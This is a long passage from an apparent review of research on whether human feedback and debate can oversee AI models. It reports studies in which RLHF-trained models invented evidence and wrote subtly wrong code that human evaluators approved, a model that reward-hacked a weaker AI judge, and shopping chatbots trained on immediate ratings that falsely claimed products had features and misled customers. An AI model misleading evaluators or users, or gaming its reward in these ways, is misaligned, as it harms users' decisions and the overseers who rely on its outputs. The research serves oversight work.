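Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. Some started in favor of one option and ended in favor of the other. The model also invented evidence, which was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. After training, the model still invented evidence or chose unrepresentative passages, as with the Belphins, but its arguments were more consistent and their flaws were subtler.

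Faulty programs from before training usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Faulty examples from after training passed every test evaluators tried, typically three to five. These tests were not used in training, so the model had not memorised them. The reward depended on two easy tests, so training favoured programs that handled easy cases, which were also what people mostly tested.

In one problem, the program is given a list of 1s and −1s and must determine, for each of several parts of the list, whether the list can be rearranged so that the numbers in that part add up to zero. Before training, the model wrote a short program with a separate function called `check`, where people could easily find the mistake. The program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests. After training, the model wrote a longer program with nested loops and no separate functions. This program passed only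 26.8% of the full set, but it passed every test the evaluators wrote.

In other examples, the program written after training was closer to working. One problem is to find how many times a driver must change to or from winter tyres that wear out after a fixed number of days. The program written before training passed 34.2% of the full tests and failed the first test that a person wrote. The program written after training passed 44.7% of the full tests and three tests written by people. It was still wrong, but people had somewhat better reason to approve of it.

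Across the whole sample, the wrong programs the model wrote after training had fewer separate functions and more complicated structures than those it wrote before. They also had fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. These differences support the idea that the programs had become harder to check, but they don't show how much each change contributed.

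Wen and colleagues tested whether a *probe*, a small program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of bad output, could catch the errors people missed. It did little better than guessing on the models from this experiment. They also tried it on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code after a trigger. Given a random faulty program and a random sound one from that model, the probe could pick out the faulty one 99.3% of the time.

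### Training on correctness itself

Reinforcement learning might make any model more persuasive, whatever the reward. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained a reading model that was rewarded only for right answers and a programming model that was rewarded only for programs that passed every test. Evaluators then judged outputs for 160 of the 250 questions.

Correctness improved in both tasks. Approval rose only slightly in one task and fell in the other, and the false acceptance rate rose much less than under the original rewards. This is evidence that the problem came from the reward and that the training software could improve the models.

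The comparison for the stories is less clear than it looks. The new reward did not encourage good explanations, and evaluators often found the explanations unconvincing. They then answered that they were not sure, which the researchers counted as a rejection. A model that explains its answers badly will therefore have a low false acceptance rate, even if people can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The programming result is more reassuring because evaluators became more confident and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

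### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on the experiment by replacing human feedback with feedback from AI models. As a first step, described in their critique *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they reran the original code for the story questions with the general reward. As in the original, the reward rose during training while correctness fell slightly. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

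They then noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues had published chose B for 88.5% of the questions. If right answers are spread evenly between the two letters, a model that always chooses B will be right half the time. The original model did roughly the same, with about 52% of its answers correct before training and 50% after.

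A likely explanation is that the code cut each story after 482 tokens (words or pieces of words) during reinforcement learning. The average story had about 5,000 tokens, so the model typically received the first tenth. Some cutting was necessary because Llama 2 can process no more than 4,096 tokens at once, but 482 is less than an eighth of that limit.

To find out how much this mattered, Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full stories and the cut versions. It judged the cut version insufficient to establish the right answer for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the questions set aside for checking. This standard is strict, because a model can sometimes guess well from partial evidence. GPT-4o's judgements are also imperfect, although it chose the right answer from the full stories more than 90% of the time.

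The reward models had even less information, since they received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story. They could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check whether it was true, so an invented quotation could score as highly as a genuine one. Khan and colleagues' judges could not read the stories either, but they had verified quotations and, in debates, an opposing expert.

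These faults made the training strongly favour persuasion, since a model that can't find the right answer can raise its reward only by arguing better. The published paper doesn't mention the cuts or that the reward models weren't given the story, and it describes the training as a standard form of RLHF.

In one respect, though, the faults make the result more surprising. The model had learned to score well with a reward model that did not have the passage, but its arguments also misled human evaluators who had the passage and three minutes to check it.

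### Running the training again

Chandna and colleagues then changed the training in three ways. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process far longer texts. They also rewrote the prompts so that the model reasoned before choosing an answer and the reward model could see which quotations matched the story word for word. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model.

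| Training run | Text supplied | Correctness | Did reward rise while correctness fell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | Cut story for the model, none for the reward model | about 52% → about 50% | Yes |
| All three changes | Full story for both | 49% → 72% | No |
| New model and prompts, old cuts | Cut story for the model, none for the reward model | Stayed near 50% | No |

With all three changes, the result reversed, and training on predicted approval made the model much more accurate. Part of the gain may have come from learning to finish its replies. In the training record, correctness started at 36%, which is worse than guessing between two options and suggests that some replies contained no usable answer. But a model that only learned to always give an answer would have reached about 50%, so most of the rise to 72% must have some other cause.

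Comparing the two new runs shows that access to the story greatly affected correctness. But the missing text alone does not explain the original rise in reward and fall in correctness, although the critique's summary attributes the pattern entirely to it. When the researchers removed the text again, the pattern did not return. It must also have depended on the older model or prompts, and the researchers did not test which. They argue that the original finding is fragile in either case, because it disappears after a modest change to the setup.

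That argument is fair about correctness. But the test for the original pattern was whether correctness fell while the reward rose, and in the original experiment correctness had fallen by less than two points, to about the level of guessing. Wen and colleagues mainly claimed that people approved of more wrong answers while correctness did not improve. The run with the old cuts restored is compatible with that claim, since the reward rose and correctness stayed near chance. Only people's verdicts on the new outputs could show whether the arguments had become more misleading.

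Nobody measured how many wrong answers people would accept in the successful run either. The model's wrong answers fell from 51% of all answers to 28%. If the false acceptance rate had risen as it did in the original experiment, from 46.7% to 70.2%, each wrong answer would have been more likely to be accepted, but the wrong answers that people accepted would still have fallen from about 24% of all answers to about 20%.

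Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings because they had a small academic computing budget and each run needed eight high-end processors for about three days. They expect the specialised reward to have the same problem as the general one, since it also worked without the story. This is likely, but they did not rerun that training.

### Milder problems with the programs

The programming task had related faults. The code cut off problem descriptions after 384 tokens, which removed part of the description in about 30% to 35% of cases, and it limited the model's programs to the same length. Missing requirements might lead a model to write a more complicated program to cover more possibilities, and the length limit might lead it to leave out the separate functions that make code easier to read. Either effect could make mistakes harder for people to find.

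But most descriptions were complete, and the reward came from running the program, so a correct program could earn the full reward. Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect on people. They did not rerun this training either, so how much the cuts contributed is unknown.

The programming result therefore depends less on the faults than the story results do. Its other weaknesses are that it rests on ten evaluators and a reward the researchers designed themselves. A developer using this reward could easily improve it by adding harder tests. The result is more useful as a demonstration of what happens when a reward copies how people check code, including what they fail to check.

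### The reply from Wen and colleagues

A longer version of the critique, posted online, includes a reply from the original researchers. They defend the reward models' flaws as a deliberate part of the experiment, which they describe as a *model organism*. In AI research, this term, borrowed from biology, means a model that researchers build to show a particular problem so that they can study it.

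They also argue that the misleading behaviour was still unintended. They did not tell the model to deceive anyone, give it examples of deception or explicitly reward deception. Many rewards have flaws that a model can exploit, and they do not think a flawed reward alone makes the resulting behaviour intentional. They add that intention is a matter of degree, and that people may reasonably draw the line in different places.

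They defend the cuts by saying that popular training software often shortens long texts. The largest AI companies may be able to afford training on full documents, but many smaller ones can't. They withheld the story from the specialised reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long article for every answer.

Both sides are partly right. Raters often do approve of claims without checking them, and a reward model trained on their verdicts would learn little about whether those claims are true. But a hurried rater still has the article and may check a suspicious quotation, while these reward models had none of its text. Shortening a text is also common, but cutting it to a tenth and then asking questions about the whole probably is not. The reply's case for studying such a setup is reasonable, but its case for calling the setup standard is weaker.

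Calling the experiment a model organism also means that it can show an effect is possible but not how common it is in ordinary training, just as fruit fly studies can show that a process is possible but not how common it is in people. The paper had contrasted its approach with studies that deliberately induce bad behaviour, so many readers would have taken its figures as an estimate of what ordinary training does.

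### How much of the result remains

The critique concerns the training and does not cast doubt on people's verdicts. Evaluators saw outputs from these particular models without knowing which came from after training, and they accepted more of the wrong outputs that did. This shows that a model can become better at misleading people without anyone telling it to, and that rising approval can hide the change from a developer without gold labels.

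The experiment is weak evidence about how large the effect is in ordinary RLHF. The missing text probably made the effect larger, since the models could earn little extra reward for being right, and the rerun with full stories shows that training on predicted approval can greatly improve correctness. The critics agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products trained on users' reactions. But they doubt that this experiment can show how often it happens when developers pay people to compare outputs carefully.

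The evaluators also gave only yes-or-no verdicts, and on only two kinds of task. Wen and colleagues suggest that more detailed feedback might be harder to exploit and that more or less skilled evaluators might give different results, but they tested neither. A rater with an hour to check each story could have caught many of the false claims, but each label would have been far more expensive.

### Newer models

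No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with people and a newer model, though some later studies have tested parts of the same idea.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how RLHF changed the language of an AI assistant. After training, more than 80% of its responses received the top satisfaction rating, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. Misleading language also became more common. On questions about politics, vague wording rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%, with smaller increases in unsupported claims and in true statements that create a false impression. These results are consistent with training making outputs both more approved of and more misleading. But they describe the outputs, and people can recognize vague or empty language, so they do not show that readers' beliefs became less accurate.

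A study by Google DeepMind avoids the problem of missing text. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve hard school-competition maths problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each problem and the full written solution, then gave eight verdicts on whether the final answer was right. The reward was the share of favourable verdicts. The researchers had the true answers but used them only to check the results.

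The judge had all the information it needed, but it was less capable than the model it was judging. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the problems. The model started slightly below that level, soon passed it, and peaked at about 73% correct. After that, the reward kept rising while correctness fell, so a developer watching only the reward would have continued training past the best version of the model. When the researchers trained the same model on the true answers instead, correctness reached about 77%.

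The judge also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. When half of all answers are right, it can be written in terms of t and f, the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts:

(t − f) / √((t + f)(2 − t − f))

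In the earlier made-up example of 100 answers, readers accepted 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones before training, which gives a coefficient of 0.41. After training, they accepted 90% and 70%, which gives 0.25. The coefficient fell because acceptance of wrong answers rose more than acceptance of right ones. It also fell steadily in the maths experiment, as the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. This happened sooner with an even weaker judge.

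So a newer and much stronger model can learn to exploit a judge that sees the whole problem. This makes it less likely that missing text was the only reason for Wen and colleagues' results. But the judge was a single, unchanging AI model, and the model in training could learn to exploit its particular weaknesses over a very large number of verdicts. People differ, and may notice faults that a small model misses. The experiment is good evidence that training on a weak judge's approval can lower correctness, but only indirect evidence about human readers.

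A repeat of the original experiment would also need harder questions. In the check by Chandna and colleagues, GPT-4o with the full stories chose the right answer to 95% of the training questions and 92% of the others, and current models are far stronger. Researchers would find few wrong answers to show people, and these might be unusually hard to recognise even before further training.

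## Do satisfied users make good decisions?

People often ask for advice to help them make a decision, and they may rate the advice before they know how the decision turns out. Their rating then depends partly on how well they expect it to turn out, and the advice itself may have shaped that expectation. Liang and colleagues tested what happens when a shopping chatbot learns from these early ratings, and whether collecting ratings after the customer knows the outcome helps.

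### Ratings before and after a purchase

The shop offers three products in a category such as televisions. The chatbot has a list of each product's price and eight features, although the list leaves some features unspecified. The customer has one absolute requirement but can't see any of the features.

Liang and colleagues score each decision by its *true utility*, which is −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and, for buying a suitable product, the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid.

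In one simulated conversation, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Options A and C both had it, at $1,860 and $1,438. Option B cost $1,010, but the list did not specify its resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings described Option B as the cheapest 8K set, and the customer bought it. That purchase scores −1 if Option B lacks 8K. A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings recommended Option C, which scores 1 (1,438 / 1,438). Option A would have scored 0.77 (1,438 / 1,860).

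Option B might have had 8K, in which case it would have scored 1 and Option C only 1,010 / 1,438, or 0.70. But because a wrong purchase is penalized so heavily, Option B is the better choice only if the customer is more than about 87% sure that it has 8K. The chatbot had no information that could justify that much confidence.

To train the chatbots, the researchers had a language model play a customer who visits two shops and picks the one with the more satisfactory service. They collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each task. For the *immediate-feedback chatbot*, the simulated customer chose between the shops straight after the conversations. For the *hindsight chatbot*, the customer decided what to buy and learned whether the product met the requirement before choosing between the shops. They call this second method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS.

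A false claim that a television has 8K can raise a customer's immediate rating because it makes the customer expect a good purchase. The claim does much less to raise the rating once the customer knows that the television doesn't have 8K. Simulating the outcome can have this effect even if the simulation is imperfect, as long as the chatbot's claims can't influence it. When a much smaller model simulated the outcomes, the trained chatbot's average utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger model.

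Some decisions take longer to turn out well or badly. Liang and colleagues calculate how much an evaluator could still be missing after seeing N steps of what follows. Suppose each step matters γ times as much as the one before, and the best and worst results of any step differ by D. The unseen steps can then change the comparison between two chatbots by at most

γ^(N+1) × D / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9 and D is 1, this limit is 9 at the start, 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. Customers can check a television's resolution on the day it arrives, but students may need months to find out whether a course was worth taking.

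In simulated tests with Llama 2, the immediate-feedback chatbot averaged about 4.9 out of 5 for satisfaction and −0.71 for utility, while the hindsight chatbot averaged about 3.8 and 0.18. The pattern was similar for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

### What happened with real people

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama 3, the immediate-feedback chatbot and the hindsight chatbot, with 200 people. In each of ten randomly chosen shopping scenarios, ten people received pre-generated replies from one chatbot and ten from the other. Participants rated the chatbot before and after buyers learned whether their product was suitable.

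| | Immediate-feedback chatbot | Hindsight chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. The difference in immediate satisfaction has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so neither chatbot is likely to have had a large advantage. But people who used the immediate-feedback chatbot scored below 0 on average, so they would have done better to buy nothing, which scores 0.

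The averages and standard deviations also show roughly how many people bought an unsuitable product. Squaring the scores turns −1 into 1 and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so if nobody overpaid for a suitable product, the share of unsuitable purchases is half the difference between the average squared score and the average score. The immediate-feedback chatbot's scores had an average of −0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.87, which gives an average squared score of 0.78. The share is then (0.78 + 0.16) / 2, or 47%, and allowing for overpayment raises it to at most 52%. The same calculation gives between 6% and 15% for the hindsight chatbot.

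These differences are much too large to be chance if all 200 results are independent, as the paper's tests assume. The results are not fully independent, because the replies came from only ten scenarios and one misleading reply could affect several people. But the paper reports that the hindsight chatbot did consistently better across the scenarios, so one or two unusual products can't explain the result.

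### Why satisfaction matched success for only one chatbot

With the hindsight chatbot, people who gave higher immediate ratings tended to make better purchases (p = 0.0005). The paper calls this correlation strong, but with 100 people that p-value corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.34. With the immediate-feedback chatbot, the correlation was not significant (p = 0.47, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.07, positive or negative).

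A customer can only react to what the chatbot has told them. If the chatbot is honest, a customer who hears that nothing suitable is available may be disappointed and will probably buy nothing, while one who hears about a cheap, suitable product will be pleased and get a good deal. Satisfaction then rises with utility. If the chatbot gives everyone good news, customers have the same reasons to be pleased whether or not a suitable product is available, and their ratings differ for other reasons, such as how generously they rate.

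*Machine Bullshit*, a July 2025 follow-up using models from the same project, shows that training on immediate satisfaction made good news from the models a less reliable sign of the truth. The table shows how often Llama 3 claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted.

| What the chatbot's list showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|
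| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The list did not specify | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Suppose a product is equally likely to have or lack the feature. Before training, a customer who heard that it had the feature could be 88% sure that it did. After training, the same claim would justify only 59% confidence.

The researchers also asked the model directly whether products had the features and measured the probability it gave to "yes". Its claims to customers followed these probabilities much less closely after training, so the false claims don't seem to come mainly from confusion about the products.

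Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, was also associated with worse decisions. Before training, utility was 0.49 points lower when a reply contained paltering, after accounting for three other kinds of misleading language. After training, the difference was 0.89 points. These differences may overstate the harm from paltering, because a chatbot has more reason to palter when the cheap product is unsuitable, and customers are more likely to make a bad purchase then anyway.

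These results come largely from language models. OpenAI's o3-mini identified the misleading language, and a language model also interpreted the chatbot's claims. The paper describes the purchases as decisions by humans in one place and by "evaluators" in another, and it does not identify who or what rated satisfaction. In the original shopping simulations, a language model both rated the chatbots and made the purchases. Two further studies, with 1,200 and 300 human participants, checked o3-mini's labels. The participants often disagreed about what counted as misleading, although o3-mini matched the majority 70% to 90% of the time. Neither study recorded what people would have bought.

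### Whose ratings trained the chatbots?

Liang and colleagues trained both of their chatbots using ratings from Llama 3.1, not from people. Their experiment with 200 people shows that users can be satisfied and misled at the same time, but not that ratings from real customers would have produced the same chatbot.

The researchers compared Llama's choices with people's. In ten scenarios, 30 people each talked to two shops' chatbots and said which shop they preferred, and Llama agreed with the majority every time. Its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. But with only ten scenarios, the true rate of agreement on the preferred shop could be as low as about 70%. Taking the majority of 30 people also hides disagreement among them, whereas a developer who collects human labels often has only one person's verdict on each comparison.

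Human ratings could still plausibly have had a similar effect. The instructions told Llama to give the lowest satisfaction score to a chatbot that provided misleading information, but Llama did not have the product list, so it could not detect this. People without the list would have the same problem, though in many real shops they could check the product page.

Hindsight ratings have a similar weakness when the customer learns only part of the outcome. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight chatbot said that only Option A, which cost $950, had them, but Option B also had them and cost $770. The customer bought Option A, for a score of 770 / 950, or 0.81. The customer would have found out that the racks were adjustable but not that a cheaper dishwasher had them too, and so would have had no reason to lower the rating. The researchers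 also trained a version with simulated customers who learned about all three products, and its satisfaction ratings followed utility more closely.

Knowing the outcome also doesn't reveal why the advice was bad. When students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues learned the right answers, they rated the frequency of errors at 5.6 out of 7 for a model that was always wrong and 4.6 for one that was wrong half the time. Without the answers, they rated both models at 4.0. But even students who had the answers thought it about equally likely that the always-wrong model was mistaken and that someone had told it to mislead them.

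### Choices without a right answer

Many purchases have no single feature that makes the choice right or wrong. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot based on one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When they told the chatbot to promote these books, 61.2% of its users chose one, compared with 22.4% of search engine users.

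People who used a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than those who searched, whether or not the chatbot tried to persuade them. But they were no more confident that their book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it. Only 22.3% of those who used the persuasive chatbot noticed any bias.

Everyone could then keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one-seventh, among people whose chatbot had tried to persuade them. It barely changed among those who had used the search engine.

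This is weaker evidence of bad decisions than the television example. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so a sponsored book could suit a reader as well as any other. People may have given up their book because they were annoyed at the manipulation rather than disappointed with the book. The fall in ratings in Liang and colleagues' experiment is easier to interpret because buyers learned something about the product itself.

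People can also approve of advice that doesn't change what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a real donation decision after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or receiving no advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic, but donations did not differ between the groups.

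Evidence from everyday use is harder to interpret because researchers rarely see what happens after a conversation. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that risked distorting a user's beliefs or values, or leading the user to act against those values. Even the most common type of severe risk appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

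A few conversations also showed what users did next. Some sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, and one said "it wasn't me". These cases show that people can regret following a chatbot's advice, but not how often users who clicked thumbs-up regretted it. Users choose which conversations to rate, and the tool mostly identified a risk of harm rather than actual harm.

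### Decisions about medical care

Medical decisions can be scored more clearly, because doctors can agree in advance on the right course of action. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, most often a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

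When the researchers gave them the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing care and significantly worse at naming conditions.

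Much of the useful information was lost in the conversations. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. Only 34% of the models' suggested conditions were relevant, and users' final lists were only slightly better, at 39%. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

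The study mainly compared decisions rather than satisfaction, so it doesn't show whether people who liked a chatbot's advice chose worse care. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But the results show that a developer can't assume people will make good decisions just because a model can give the right answer.

They also raise a problem for training with simulated users. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with GPT-4o, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. They also did well in different scenarios from real people. Llama predicted people's purchases well in the shopping task, but choosing among three televisions is much simpler than describing symptoms and interpreting the reply. If a simulated patient understands vague advice that a real patient would misunderstand,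 the simulated outcome will be good, and a method such as RLHS could reward the chatbot for being vague.

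## Do human judges reach the right answer more often when two models argue?

In studies with human judges, debate between two models has produced results ranging from no benefit to large gains in accuracy. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems that know more than the people supervising them. In a debate, the second model has a reason to point out the first one's errors. The method depends on lies being easier to refute than to tell convincingly.

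### The same question in consultancy and debate

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, used a story in which an alien ship carries off a group of people. The question is what the ship's main concern is. The right answer is to deliver the passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is to deliver them unharmed to the bounty hunters pursuing them. Judges in the experiment could open the story, but suppose a judge can't.

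In consultancy, the judge might get an expert who has to defend the wrong answer. The expert can quote the ship's warning that "my masters will be displeased" if the passengers arrive damaged, and argue that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The quotation is genuine but fits both answers. If the judge asks for more evidence, the expert can quote a line comparing the passengers to rabbits in a snare and leave out anything less sinister.

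In debate, the opposing expert can quote the line that the consultant would leave out: "My masters merely wish to question and examine you." The same expert can also point out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove this, but the other expert could disprove a false claim of this kind with a single line from the story, so the lack of a reply gives the judge some evidence that the claim is true. This works only if the honest expert finds the right passage and the judge notices that nobody has answered it.

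### Two experiments that found no benefit

Earlier the same year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, had tested arguments without replies. Fourteen professional writers read the stories and wrote short arguments for right and wrong answers, each with up to three quotations. Then 194 crowd workers, who could search the full story, had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. They saw the story alone, the story with both writers' quotations, or the story with both the quotations and the arguments.

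On about half of the questions, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations and 71.7% with the quotations and arguments. Workers also did best with quotations and no arguments on the remaining questions, for which the researchers had chosen the wrong answers in slightly different ways. Workers were slightly more likely to choose an answer if its argument was longer, although arguments for right and wrong answers were equally long.

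The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so nobody had pointed out the errors in them. In the two-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues therefore had ten writers add counter-arguments. They also gave judges up to five minutes per judgement and let them abstain. The 16 judges were the more accurate half of a pilot group. They were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% with arguments and counter-arguments. On the questions they answered, they were right about 81% of the time without arguments and 78% with them. When the researchers paid judges more to abstain if unsure, both figures were about 83%. None of these differences was significant.

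In both experiments, the comparison group had access to the story and to the quotations each side had picked as its best evidence. The results therefore show that arguments add little for readers who have both, but not whether a debate would help someone who has neither. Some questions also asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and the researchers noted that both answers to these could be defensible.

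### Questioning a single assistant

People can also try to get correct answers from one unreliable model without a second model arguing against it. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), participants answered four-option questions with the help of a chatbot that often made mistakes. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others were about long stories that participants had five minutes to search.

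| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People using the chatbot did much better than people alone or the chatbot alone. They also beat the best result the researchers could get from the chatbot with more elaborate prompts, which was about 66% on each task. Participants learned to trust the chatbot's facts more than its long chains of reasoning. Some restarted the conversation and asked about each option separately to see whether its answers were consistent. With the stories, they asked for quotations and checked them against the text.

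This was easier than consultancy because the chatbot was meant to help and nobody had told it to defend a wrong answer. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning worked. The researchers excluded one participant from each task who had done far better alone than the others, leaving four people's results per task. With those two included, the unaided baselines would have been about 63% and 57%. Even so, the experiment shows that people can learn a lot from an unreliable source if they can question it freely and it isn't set up to mislead them.

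### Debates about a story the judge can't read

Michael and colleagues tested judges whose source might be trying to mislead them. Nineteen people took turns as judges and experts. In sessions with human experts, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies (p = 0.04). In 91% of debates, the judges' starting estimates were within five points of 50%, so they could hardly have guessed the answers from the questions.

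When GPT-4 played the experts, however, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, a difference that could easily be chance. Separating consultants who defended right answers from those who defended wrong ones helps explain this. The table's figures for human consultants who defended the right answer, and for overall approval, assume that consultants did so exactly half the time.

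| | Human consultants | GPT-4 consultants |
|---|---|---|
| Judges agreed when the consultant was right | about 88% | 74% |
| Judges agreed when the consultant was wrong | 40% | 13% |
| Approval | about 64% | about 44% |
| Judge accuracy | 74% | 80% |

Human consultants won about 20 points more approval than GPT-4, but judges were slightly less accurate with them. When GPT-4 defended a wrong answer, it was so unconvincing that judges hardly needed an opponent to see that the answer was wrong. GPT-4 was also a weak debater, quoting about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters and often repeating quotations it had already used.

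Michael and colleagues suggest that as experts become more skilled, judges become more accurate with debate and less accurate with consultancy. On average, judges were six points more accurate with human debaters than with GPT-4 debaters, and six points less accurate with human consultants than with GPT-4 consultants, which fits this suggestion, but neither difference was statistically significant. They also added consultancy and GPT-4 months after the human debates had begun, and the group of participants changed over time, so some of the differences may come from who took part and when.

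Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, even though human debaters revealed less of the story on average (3.5%) than human consultants did (5.8%). In about half of the mistaken verdicts in consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In debates, the most common problem was that the honest debater left out important evidence, which contributed to 46% of mistakes. In another 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply. The breakdowns for consultancy and debate are each based on only about 25 mistakes.

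### Stronger debaters and selected judges

Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the expert, with a separate step to select the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each argument. Judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Unaided judges were right 60% of the time, but on a different set of questions. Debate had a clear advantage over consultancy here, unlike in the earlier study with GPT-4 experts.

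Software again marked the genuine quotations, and judges knew to trust only those. The researchers also limited both kinds of transcript to 900 words, so debate didn't give judges more to read.

The 88% figure is probably higher than untrained people would achieve, because the judges were more practised than typical raters. The researchers recruited 30 people, trained them over several weeks and kept 21 for the main test, based on how well their verdicts agreed with other judges' and how well they explained them. The selection didn't use the correct answers, so a developer could use the same method when nobody knows them, but it could also favour judges who share the same mistakes.

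Judges who could question the debaters between rounds had the same accuracy as judges who only read a finished transcript. Questions from the judge may add little when an opponent is already looking for weak points.

Judges' confidence was also more useful after debates. Judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right. If overall accuracy was 88%, about 77% of the other verdicts were also right, so judges were underconfident in them, which is much safer than overconfidence for a developer collecting labels.

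As in the human debates, judges most often made mistakes because the honest debater chose poor quotations. In consultancy, they again made mistakes most often because they failed to get the key quotations from a dishonest consultant.

### When judges already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested debate on COVID-19, a subject people feel more strongly about than an obscure science-fiction story. Of the judges, 34 held mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 were sceptical of those views. GPT-4o played the experts in both debate and consultancy, and could cite reference material.

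| Judges | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, partly because consultancy had made them less accurate. Among sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points and could be chance. The paper describes the 15.2-point difference as an improvement and reports that debate helped mainstream judges most.

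Debate's advantage over consultancy for mainstream judges came entirely from misleading them less often. With both methods, these judges changed a wrong answer to a right one in about 15.5% of sessions. But they changed a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions.

The paper's detailed results show that the two groups responded differently to consultancy mainly when the consultant was wrong. Mainstream judges ended up agreeing with a wrong consultant about 71% of the time, and sceptics about 53%. When the consultant was right, the figures were 86% and 82%. People who doubt official advice may also be warier of a confident AI adviser, but the experiment did not test this.

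The two groups were about equally accurate before they heard any arguments, which suggests that a person's general view of the pandemic is a poor predictor of how well they judge specific claims. For example, someone who strongly supports masks could easily misjudge one of the claims, that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

Consultancy also left judges badly overconfident. Their Brier score was 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. After debates it was 0.231, only slightly better than 0.25.

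### A 2026 experiment without hidden texts

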